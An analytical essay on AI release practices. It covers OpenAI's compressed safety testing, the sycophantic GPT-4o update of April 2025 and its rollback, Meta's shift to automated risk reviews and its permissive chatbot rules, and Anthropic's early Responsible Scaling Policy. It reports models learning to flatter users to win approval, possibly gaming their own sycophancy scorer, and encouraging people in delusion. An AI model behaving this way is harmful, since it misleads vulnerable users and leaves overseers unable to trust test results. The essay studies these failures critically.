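In April 2025, Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups "just days" to evaluate its latest models, compared with several months before. Her article cites eight people familiar with the testing, according to the opening reproduced in Goldbach's *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4 was tested for six months, but testers had only days for o3. One person then testing a model called the push "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests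 in 'reckless' AI push*.

The two figures may not be comparable, because six months could cover all the safety work on GPT-4, including the safeguards, while "days" could be the time one outside group had with o3. The shortened week of testing for GPT-4o suggests that testing times began to shrink well before 2025. Held told the Post in July 2024 that OpenAI would allow more time in future. If the Financial Times's sources are right, some testers still did not have more time nine months later.

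Its sources also complained that OpenAI ran some of the tests on checkpoints that the company then continued to develop. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

A fixed launch date makes it tempting to test an earlier checkpoint. If researchers keep changing a model until a week before launch, testers can have at most a week with the version that users will get. They can get more time only by starting on an earlier checkpoint, but then they are testing a version the company will not release. For GPT-4o, the preparedness team planned to start when it received the model and accepted a short test.

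Testing early is still useful if testers treat the results as provisional. They can find weaknesses in an early checkpoint, write tests for them and run those tests again on the final model. OpenAI's description of its GPT-4o work seems to match the first part of this process. The risk is that a company will report the early results as if they applied to the released model. OpenAI could support its claim that the versions were nearly identical by running the same tests on both and publishing the scores. Even if the average scores were similar, the model could have changed in one narrow area, such as how often it refuses dangerous requests in biology.

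### Efficient tests and shortened tests

OpenAI said the tests were shorter because automation had made them more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The automation explanation is plausible for part of the work, since a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight and score the answers. Automation saves less time when experts have to probe a model for weaknesses nobody has thought of, or when a committee has to decide what an odd result means.

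OpenAI had committed to training models further on specialised data to test how much they could help someone trying to make a biological weapon. The Financial Times reported that the company had done this only with older, less capable models. The Decoder adds that the safety report for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, includes such a result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. Efficiency gains, such as those from faster computers, would not explain why OpenAI did not run these tests on newer models. OpenAI answered that no standard requires such tests, and that it follows best practices and documents them openly.

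Windows Central relays a claim from the Financial Times that testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. A one-week test would presumably have missed them. Testers of later models knew about those capabilities and could look for them sooner, so some of the reduction in testing time since GPT-4 may be harmless. A company could check this by continuing to test after a launch for as long as it used to test beforehand. If the extra weeks of testing rarely found anything serious, the shorter test would look justified.

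Efficient tests should also sometimes finish early. If they always end just as the launch arrives, the launch date is probably determining their length. The dry runs for GPT-4o did make testing more efficient, and the team apparently completed the tests it had planned. But the team had no time to spare, and the representative who defended the work also told the Post that his team had concluded, "Let's not do it again."

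Outsiders can rarely make these comparisons, because they don't know when testing started, when it ended or which checkpoint the testers used. A developer could state all three facts in a few lines of a system card. Andrew Strait, a former Google DeepMind researcher then at the Ada Lovelace Institute, told the Post that the public has "no meaningful assurances" that companies faithfully follow their internal policies.

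Reliable testing times for models released in 2026 are hard to find. Schedules evidently still mattered, since executives gave an instruction that year to keep tests on schedule. Some evidence also suggests that the older tests no longer covered enough. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company had trained to work on difficult problems for long periods. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring before it restored limited access. Some failures of such a model may appear only after it has worked for a long time, and automation can do little to shorten a test that has to wait for them.

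## The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025

A year after the hurried launch of GPT-4o, OpenAI released an update that made the model flatter people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Some of OpenAI's testers had felt before the release that something was wrong, but the company went ahead because test scores were good and users who had tried the update liked it. Lack of testing time does not seem to have been the problem.

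A sycophantic chatbot flatters its users or endorses what they say, even when this is against their interest. It may praise a hopeless business plan, agree with a groundless fear, or encourage someone to act on an impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a sycophantic model as one that "single-mindedly" pursues human approval. OpenAI already discouraged this behaviour in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave.

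### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Sam Altman said it had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users soon began posting examples of absurd praise. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that when one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Fortune described a screenshot in which the model enthusiastically encouraged a person who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet".

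Staff watched the complaints and their own usage data over the weekend, and by Sunday they agreed the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, because this was quick to do. On Monday, 28 April, they began switching everyone back to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In it, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, but it gave few details. On 2 May OpenAI published a much longer account, which describes each check the update had gone through.

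### What the checks found

OpenAI's automated tests, which it calls offline evaluations, "generally looked good", including those that covered behaviour. The company later admitted that the tests were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy.

The safety evaluations could stop a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users, such as someone asking for help with a crime. They also covered the model's answers to questions about suicide and health. Sycophancy doesn't fit easily into tests for malicious use, because a flattering answer often harms the person who receives it, and that person may have asked for nothing forbidden.

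OpenAI tested for some kinds of bad behaviour by the model, such as deception and hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact). But it used these tests more to track progress than to block launches, so a bad result would not necessarily have changed the launch plan.

OpenAI had no deployment test of either kind for sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but the company had not yet made their work part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was working on a sycophancy test in April, and that Anthropic had developed one in 2022. So OpenAI knew about the risk and could have tested for it. Even a tracked test might have helped, since the worried testers could have cited a poor score against the good ones.

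OpenAI also has experienced model designers talk to each candidate model, in sessions it calls "vibe checks", to catch faults that automated tests and A/B tests might miss. Some of the designers said this model "felt" slightly off.

The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. Its results suggested that the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, citing four employees, report that engineers had produced many candidate versions and put the few with the best intelligence and safety scores into A/B tests. Users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

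### How separate improvements combined

In post-training, OpenAI uses several reward signals to score a model's answers for correctness, helpfulness, safety and appeal to users. The weight engineers give each signal shapes the model's personality.

The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, fresher data and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. Each had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

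An example with invented numbers shows how two changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose a user asks about a bad business idea, and the model could give a candid answer or a flattering one. The candid answer scores higher on the primary signal, but users rate the flattering one higher. Engineers are considering two changes, and each would move 20% of the total weight from the primary signal to signals that reward pleasing the user.

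| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the primary signal | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Score from user approval | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Total after either change alone (80% primary, 20% approval) | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Total after both changes (60% primary, 40% approval) | 0.64 | 0.72 |

The candid answer still gets the higher reward if only one of the changes is made, so engineers who test them separately would find nothing wrong. Training pushes the model towards flattery when the changes are combined. The real system has more signals, and OpenAI offered its explanation only as an early assessment. Staff later gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a simpler explanation, that training had put too much weight on the exchanges that users liked.

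OpenAI evaluated the combined model before launch, so it had a chance to notice the interaction. But its offline tests did not measure sycophancy, and its A/B test was misleading because OpenAI judged the model by users' approval after training it partly on that approval. If training teaches a model to win approval by flattery, the flattery will look like an improvement in this kind of A/B test.

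Fortune (2026), reporting on a study of sycophantic advice, observed that users might appreciate, at least in the moment, a chatbot that makes them feel better about a wrong choice. A trial that collects immediate reactions will therefore tend to miss harm that users discover later.

### Why the figures outweighed the testers

OpenAI said it had to choose whether to withhold the update, despite good evaluations and A/B results, "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

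OpenAI's question made launching the default. The testers' doubts had to be strong enough to stop the launch, which could proceed without anyone explaining why the testers felt uneasy. If the company had instead asked whether it understood the new behaviour well enough to release it to everyone, the answer would probably have been no.

Doubts that aren't quantified are also hard to act on. If a model fails a test on 8% of questions, engineers can read the failures, fix something and run the test again. If they hear only that the model feels slightly off, they don't know what to change or how long the repair will take, and an executive who delays the launch for that reason can't easily say when the delay will end. Under production pressure, this makes the complaint seem weaker than it is.

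Quantitative results can also seem to settle a disagreement they have little to do with. The A/B test measured fairly well whether users liked the model in a short trial, while the testers were judging whether its behavior followed the Model Spec. Both groups could be right, and adding more users to the trial would only have made the measure of user preference more precise.

The A/B test measured how often people came back, which mattered to the business. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure by April 2025, when Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. The testers thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going, but that eagerness may well be one reason for the product team's best result, which was that people came back more often.

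The decision to launch had some justification at the time. Only some of the testers had doubts, and they described the problem as slight. OpenAI has not said how often testers had doubts about earlier updates that turned out to be fine. If they objected to most updates, a rule that their doubts always stop a launch would have blocked most of them. But OpenAI could have spent a few days testing for the problem before deciding whether to launch. For example, it could have given the old and new versions a hundred foolish plans, including the cereal cafe, and counted how often each version praised them.

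The accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. On 2 May OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told the Times that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that HH validated users with over-the-top language, which is a much more specific complaint than "slightly off".

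The two versions can both be true if the discussion in the channel never became part of the formal test results. The decision-makers may then have received a vaguer warning than the one the team had worked out, which would be an example of structural secrecy. OpenAI did say that staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". But OpenAI may also have played down the warning in public, or employees may have remembered it as more specific than it was once the word "sycophancy" was widely known. Dated messages from the channel would help settle this.

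### Why a subtle update got less scrutiny

OpenAI expected the update to be "fairly subtle" and did not announce its changes proactively. The company's process was to test potentially frontier models for severe risks such as cyberattacks, and to red-team those models and risky new product features. It published system cards, which describe its safety testing, only for "big new launches". The update was a new version of a model that people had used for almost a year, so it would not ordinarily have qualified for severe-risk tests, red teaming or a system card.

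As with GPT-4.1, this way of sorting releases worked better for dangerous capabilities than for risks that depend on how a model treats people. The update affected as many people as a major launch would have, and there was no new product name to alert them that the chatbot they were confiding in had changed.

Testers also normally compare a new version with the current one, which can hide a gradual drift. The version before HH, released in late March and known internally as GG, was also sycophantic. Testers who had spent a month with GG may have found HH only slightly worse, even though it differed more from the model of a year earlier. That would be normalisation of deviance, but no one involved has said it happened. A company could guard against it by also comparing each update with a fixed older version.

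### Whether the quick reversal shows the process working

On a more favourable reading of the episode, gradual release and monitoring worked. OpenAI recognised the fault within about two days of completing the rollout and started the rollback a day later. It then published the causes and admitted that it had made the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a software developer who had criticised OpenAI's first explanation as thin, compared the second to a good outage postmortem, the report that engineers write after a service fails. OpenAI also argued that tests will never catch everything, and that real-world use helps it find subtle problems in tone or style. This is surely true of some problems, and a company that tried to find every problem beforehand might never release anything.

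The argument is weaker for sycophancy, because people inside OpenAI had noticed it before the launch. The gradual rollout didn't limit the harm much either, since OpenAI went from the first users to everyone in about a day. Complaints came quickly because the updated model's flattery was ridiculous. Users will post screenshots of a chatbot praising soggy cereal, which helps expose obvious flattery, but a person who is slowly becoming convinced of a delusion is unlikely to report that the chatbot agrees too much.

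ChatGPT was still sycophantic after the rollback, though less so. Altman had written in a post during the episode that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and these included GG, the version that OpenAI restored. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't want to go back further because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI adjusted the restored model's system prompt, but its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that system prompts have a more limited effect than changes in post-training.

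There had also been an earlier warning in March, when Altman and other leaders received emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases cannot show how much harm HH did, because it was available for only a few days. Adam Raine, for example, had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, before OpenAI released HH. The cases are better evidence about the longer period when milder versions were the default. The rollback dealt fairly well with the update that had drawn the complaints, but much less well with the behaviour that had preceded it.

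### The promised repairs

OpenAI promised on 2 May to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It would do this even if it had only rough measurements or testers' impressions to go on, and even if A/B results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight in final decisions, and sometimes run an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model and comment on it before launch. It promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

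The clearest evidence that OpenAI followed through is in the system card for GPT-5, released in August 2025. OpenAI reported that it had trained the model to be less sycophantic. On its sycophancy test, where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast main model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. The company also measured sycophancy during early A/B tests, the kind of test that had favored the sycophantic update in April. In a random sample of real answers, the fast model was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o for free users and 75% less often for paying users.

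These figures may make the model look less sycophantic than it is. OpenAI had scored the model's answers for sycophancy during training and used the score as a reward. If its tests used the same scoring method, the model may have learned to satisfy the scorer, much as HH had learned to satisfy users. A test by people who had no part in the training would be more convincing.

The card is also weak evidence that sycophancy had become a blocking concern. In the section on sycophancy, OpenAI gave no score that would have stopped the launch and did not mention an alpha phase or the opinions of hands-on testers. The card does show how much OpenAI still relies on judgement, even in tests of forbidden content. GPT-5's fast model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative material, but OpenAI released it anyway. It noted that another of its models had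 a similar score on the hate speech test, that reviewers had judged the failures on sexual material to be minor, and that it would work on both.

OpenAI took longer to add tests for related behaviour. In October 2025, its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced tests for unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT and for conversations in which users show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. The company ran them on the default model of 15 August and on the improved version released on 3 October. The share of acceptable answers rose from 51% to 98% for emotional reliance, and from 27% to 93% for mental health. OpenAI had chosen cases that its existing models handled badly, so the low August scores do not represent ordinary conversations. It confirmed that neither test had been available when the August model launched. By then, more than three months had passed since it acknowledged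 that its research on emotional reliance was not part of the release process.

The October update also hallucinated slightly more, with the rate on a standard set of factual questions rising from 49% to 52%. Hallucination was one of the behaviours that OpenAI had promised to treat as a possible reason to block a launch. A company could reasonably accept this increase in exchange for much better answers to people in distress. But without a published limit, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI considered delaying the update because of it.

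Later system cards give less information about sycophancy testing. The first seven safety evaluations listed in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) cover topics such as forbidden content, health and the accidental destruction of data, and none has sycophancy in its title. OpenAI may still test for it as part of a broader evaluation.

### What a sycophancy test can and cannot catch

After the rollback, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who had led its testing for dangerous capabilities, argued in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) that the company should definitely have had tests for sycophancy. He also asked what such tests would have shown and whether OpenAI had solved the problem. Fortune (2025) reported experts' view that there was no easy fix and that a full solution would require substantial changes in how developers train models.

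*FIGS* (2026) supports this caution. It tested eight recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in 390 conversations that might draw out sycophancy, and found that they were often sycophantic. About 94% of the failures came after the model's first reply. Single-question tests, which the Raines' lawyers say OpenAI mostly used for GPT-4o, would therefore miss most of them.

Making a model less sycophantic can also make it worse at responding when validation or agreement is appropriate. When the researchers instructed the models to put accuracy first, all eight became less sycophantic but did worse in 110 other conversations in which validating the user was appropriate. In these conversations, GPT-6 Astra's failure rate rose from 0.9% to 15.5%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash's rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) raises a similar concern about facts,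 that a model can score better on a sycophancy test by rejecting corrections even when the user is right. A blocking test for sycophancy should therefore be paired with a second test that checks whether the model can still be kind and accept a correction.

OpenAI's users noticed this trade-off before the researchers measured it. Some complained that GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o and felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Turley told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI was under more competitive pressure than ever. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Altman also called for "better use of user signals". That could mean giving less weight to approval won by flattery, but a team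 with a target for daily users has a reason to count that approval in full.

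## Meta's product risk reviews, 2020 to 2026

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, sorts far more product changes by risk than OpenAI does. It reviews well over a thousand a month before they reach users, and it built much of this process because the American government ordered it to. Most of the changes have little to do with new AI models. In 2025, however, Meta began giving much of the reviewing to an AI system, and the teams that wanted to launch a product began supplying the facts it relied on.

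### What the government ordered

In 2012, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, settled a privacy case with Facebook (now Meta). It later accused the company of breaking that settlement. In July 2019, Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty and follow stricter rules. The agreement took effect after the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2020) issued an opinion on it the following April.

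The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019) requires Meta to conduct a privacy review before it introduces any new or modified product, service or practice that uses personal information. The review must cover the risks, the safeguards against them, and whether Meta tells users enough. Meta must then record the result as approval, conditional approval or rejection.

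If a change presents a "material risk", the company must also list in writing any other safeguards it knew of but did not adopt, and explain why it left out each one. The order's examples of material risk include products directed to minors and products that involve health, financial or biometric information.

An outside assessor examines the whole programme every two years for 20 years. According to an FTC announcement, the assessor must not rely primarily on what Facebook's managers assert. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, must personally certify the company's compliance, which exposes him to civil and criminal penalties, according to an FTC fact sheet.

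The order still leaves the decision on each product to Meta. It sets no level of risk above which Meta must reject a change, and it doesn't require a person to do the review. It also requires Meta to reconsider its programme when more efficient technology becomes available, which helps the company's case for automation. The order covers only personal information. It uses "integrity" to mean protecting data from corruption or falsification, while Meta's staff use the word for problems such as violent content and falsehoods. Much of what Meta's reviewers later checked, such as whether a feature would spread false claims, therefore seems to have gone beyond what the FTC required.

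### How people did the reviews

In an older description of the process, Meta wrote that experts in law, policy, engineering, security and other fields examined each project together and decided what the product team had to change before launch. If they could not agree, they took the dispute to a central group of leaders and, if necessary, to Zuckerberg. A separate technical check before launch established whether engineers had built the agreed safeguards.

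These reviews could delay a launch. Facebook's *Sharing Progress on Our Privacy Work* (2020) describes how the company held back a grant programme for small businesses in Europe until it had validated the safeguards for applicants' data. Facebook chose this example itself, and the programme probably mattered less to it commercially than a new Instagram feature would have.

In January 2025, Meta reported that it reviewed an average of 1,400 products, features and data practices a month (Meta, 2025). A more recent edition of the same document, Meta's *Privacy progress update*, puts the average at 1,800, or about 85 every working day.

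### The plan to automate

Allyn and Bond (2025) reported in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, for the American broadcaster NPR, that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. They had obtained internal documents, including a slide describing the new procedure. A product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases receives an "instant decision" from an AI-driven system. The decision lists the risks and the requirements the team has to meet. Before launch, the team itself verifies that it has met them.

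Previously, a change could not go out to billions of users until the risk assessors had approved it. Under the new procedure, people would still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default. The product team would decide whether to ask for a human review. Meta was considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people and integrity, as well as privacy. Decisions about products and data in the European Union would stay with Meta's Irish headquarters.

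Several current and former employees objected. A former executive told NPR that launching more things faster with "less rigorous scrutiny and opposition" would create higher risks. An employee close to the reviews called the change "fairly irresponsible", because the reviewers were there to provide a human view of how things could go wrong. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, accepted that automation could streamline the reviews but thought their quality would suffer if the company pushed it too far.

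Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and auditing them, and that human experts would still handle "novel and complex issues". This is consistent with the 90% figure if nine in ten changes really are minor. It is harder to reconcile with the plan to include risks to young people in the automation, because the FTC's order treats a product directed to minors as an example of material risk. But a feature for users of all ages may not count as "directed to minors", even if many teenagers use it.

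Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, gave a fuller answer in *Meta's risk evolution* (2025), a video interview by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he said, according to an IAPP report. He confirmed that the process used a questionnaire and gave an instant decision, but said the system applied rules that people had written beforehand. A rule might set out how a new product must delete data. The system would send anything it flagged, or anything the rules did not cover, to a person.

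Sherman and NPR's sources partly disagreed about what counts as a decision. If people write a rule and software applies it to a thousand projects, Sherman can fairly say that people made the policy. The objectors worried about whether anyone outside the product team would look at a particular project before launch. Sherman's example ended with a human review. By October, however, Meta's procedure for low-risk updates was an AI review followed by a human audit, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), relaying a New York Times report.

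### When the team that wants to launch fills in the form

A questionnaire gives the product team control over the facts the decision depends on. The software may apply every rule correctly and still reach the wrong result because an answer was wrong or incomplete. Suppose a team is adding a chatbot to a messaging app and must state on the form whether the feature is aimed at children. The team truthfully answers no, because it designed the feature for everyone. A human reviewer might then ask how many children use the app, but the form will include that question only if its writers thought of it.

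Nobody in this example has lied. Several answers may be defensible, as with labels such as "experimental" at Google, and one of them leads to a quicker launch. An instant decision could make choosing that answer more tempting, because a team that tries different answers would soon learn which ones bring extra requirements. A company can discourage this by recording every changed answer and having someone outside the team look at the changes.

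Krieger objected that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta does not mainly judge them on privacy. He also told Allyn and Bond that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Allyn and Bond report that Meta evaluates product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Meta says privacy is a core component of performance evaluation for its engineering teams. The company can judge teams on both, but a manager sees a late launch immediately, while a privacy problem may appear a year later, when the engineer who answered the questionnaire has moved to another team.

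Self-assessment can work. The product team knows its own feature best, and outside reviewers also depend on what the team tells them. American aviation regulators have similarly let Boeing employees certify parts of the company's aircraft. But a reviewer who can ask follow-up questions may find what the team left out.

Audits meant to catch the remaining errors may miss serious ones, which may be too rare for a small random sample to find. Suppose Meta automates 90% of 1,800 monthly reviews, or 1,620, and 1% of those decisions, about 16, are seriously wrong. If auditors examine a random 5% of the automated decisions, they will on average find fewer than one of the 16 each month, probably after the product has reached users. (The error and audit rates are invented.) Auditors would find more serious errors by choosing the projects that look riskiest, but if they judge risk by the questionnaire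 answers, they will tend to miss projects whose answers were misleading.

### The case for automation

Human review on this scale also has problems. Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026) that experts often spent hours gathering information and completing standard forms before a review could start. He was defending his own programme, but the complaint is believable. Where a long queue means that reviewers only glance at simple cases, an automated check might well be better.

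Written rules also make decisions more uniform. Two reviewers might set different deadlines for deleting the same kind of data, but a written rule sets one deadline for every team. Engineers also know the deadline when they start work, while the design is still easy to change. Meta has put hundreds of reusable requirements of this kind into its system.

Software can check some things without relying on the product team's answers, which is probably the best reply to Krieger. Protti describes a system that scans proposals and code for problems during development and keeps monitoring products afterwards. Meta (2025) described a platform that engineers use to detect possible privacy issues, send them to the responsible teams and verify the fixes. A code scan may show that a feature stores location data when the team says it doesn't, but it is much less likely to predict how a lonely 14-year-old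 will respond to a chatbot.

Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told NPR that a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI, "because humans can only do so much in a period of time". She added that people still have to check the systems. Meta similarly argued that automating routine cases would leave experts more time for difficult ones, but this works only if the company keeps enough experts.

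### Fewer reviewers

In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) says the company did not give a number, but The Week reports that it dismissed more than 100 people, most of whom reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks. GRC Report's *Meta Cuts Roles in Risk Division as Automation Expands Across Workforce* lists product risk programme managers among the roles cut. Protti told staff in a memo that a more consistent and automated process had delivered "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* quotes him as concluding that "we don't need as many roles".

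The cuts do not prove that Meta weakened its checks on difficult cases, since fewer routine reviews require fewer reviewers. Judging that would require knowing how many experts remained and how many cases they handled. But Meta evidently used some of the time saved by automation to cut staff. The Week also relays reports that executives had grown frustrated with the risk team for slowing product development. If those reports are accurate, production pressure may have influenced how many reviewers the company thought it needed.

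Protti wrote that by March 2026, AI was doing a first pass in most cases while experts checked its accuracy and concentrated on new and high-impact problems. He described the goal as a culture in which manual processes are "the fallback — not the default". He called the results clear, but published no error rates for the old system or the new one. Meta could compare them by giving a few hundred past proposals, ideally including some that later caused trouble, to both the software and a panel of experts, then counting the serious risks each missed.

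Two months later Meta began laying off 8,000 employees as it tried to become an "AI-first" company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Meta begins laying off 8,000 employees amid A.I. transformation* (2026). That figure covers the whole company, so we can't tell from it what happened to risk review.

In an October 2025 letter, the Center for Digital Democracy (2025) urged the FTC to enforce its order against Meta, citing the duty to assess each new or modified product that uses consumer data. Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that Meta's lawyer told a federal judge that his court, not the FTC, had exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement.

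Meta accepted another outside check in August 2026, when it settled a case with 29 states over alleged harms to young people. An independent auditor, chosen by Meta and a committee of the states, will evaluate the settlement's measures, such as age checks and time limits for teenagers, according to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms*. The auditor will examine whether Meta carries out these measures, not whether new features are safe to launch.

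### The chatbot rules

Two months before the October cuts, Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025) revealed an internal document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". In more than 200 pages, it defined what the staff and contractors who built and trained Meta's chatbots should treat as acceptable chatbot behaviour. According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries the Reuters report, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document.

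The rules nevertheless allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They also let it argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and write false stories about real people if it added a disclaimer. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He also admitted that the company had enforced those policies inconsistently.

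"Erroneous" could mean that someone added the examples after the approvals, that the approvers never read them, or that the approvers read them and judged them badly. The text permitted remarks on a child's attractiveness but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Its writers had apparently thought about where to put the limit, which is some evidence against a careless mistake. Dated drafts with the approvers' comments would show much more. Senator Edward Markey, in a letter to Meta, called the inclusion of the passage "inexplicable".

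The document also stated that its rules did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" answers, which may have made it easier to approve. Someone who thinks a chatbot should never flirt with a child might still accept a passage presented as the limit of what Meta would tolerate, especially if they assumed the chatbot would rarely go that far.

People approved these rules, which weakens the assumption that people will catch what software misses. Protti calls humans the "architects" of Meta's automated review system because they write its rules, and Meta turns senior experts' decisions about new AI products into requirements for later projects. If the experts approve a bad rule, software will apply it to every project the rule covers. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, similarly argued that AI could not overcome Meta's flawed policies.

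### What many signatures do to responsibility

A long list of approvers can all sign off on a document without anyone having judged it as a whole, even if each brings expertise that the others lack. A lawyer may read it for legal liability, a policy specialist for the likely public reaction, and an engineer for whether a model can follow it. Each can do that job properly and assume that someone else has asked whether a chatbot should talk romantically with a child. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. People feel less obliged to act when they believe that others could.

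A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose one person who knows she alone is responsible has a 50% chance of noticing a bad passage and objecting to it. Five people who read independently and just as carefully would catch it about 97% of the time. But if each of the five relies on the others and has only a 10% chance of objecting, together they would catch it about 41% of the time, so the company would get a worse check from five signatures than from one careful reader.

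Approvers also influence one another. The second person to sign sees that a colleague has already accepted the text, and the last has to reopen a settled matter to object. In a job advertisement for a *Privacy Program Manager, AI Product*, Meta asks the person running reviews of AI products to work towards "consensus-based" solutions. Seeking consensus can bring out objections if people first state their views separately. If they are only asked to agree to a finished draft, silence will count as consent, and the signatures will show that nobody objected strongly enough to stop it.

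Making one named person accountable is a partial remedy. The FTC did this when it required Zuckerberg to certify compliance, but he certifies the programme as a whole and cannot read every review. Meta could give each chapter of a 200-page document a named owner, who would have to defend its most permissive examples to someone who did not help write them.

The order's written statement for risky products is useful here too, because the company has to explain why it rejected each safeguard it knew about, whereas approvers can sign without giving a reason. If the chatbot rules had needed such a statement, someone would have had to explain in writing to the other approvers why Meta should not prohibit romantic conversations with children.

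## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote its own rule for when it may release a model, whereas Meta reviews its products partly because the American government ordered it to. Anthropic adopted its rule, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The changelog in the 8 July edition of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions. Anthropic loosened one requirement eight days before a major launch. The policy's best-known promise was to pause if Anthropic's safeguards were not ready, and in February 2026 the company made that promise conditional on what its competitors do.

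### The rule of 2023

Anthropic (2023) built the policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level paired a capability threshold with the safeguards a model at that level would need. Anthropic placed its models of the time at ASL-2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. It would also reach ASL-3 if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing whether it could act and copy itself without human help.

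Anthropic had to protect the weights of an ASL-3 model against theft before it continued training, and add protections against misuse before anyone used the model. If its models outgrew its safeguards, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It would loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments.

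The policy also committed Anthropic to testing its models every three months and each time their "effective compute" rose fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that older methods would have needed to produce the same model. Anthropic aimed to design tests that gave a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous.

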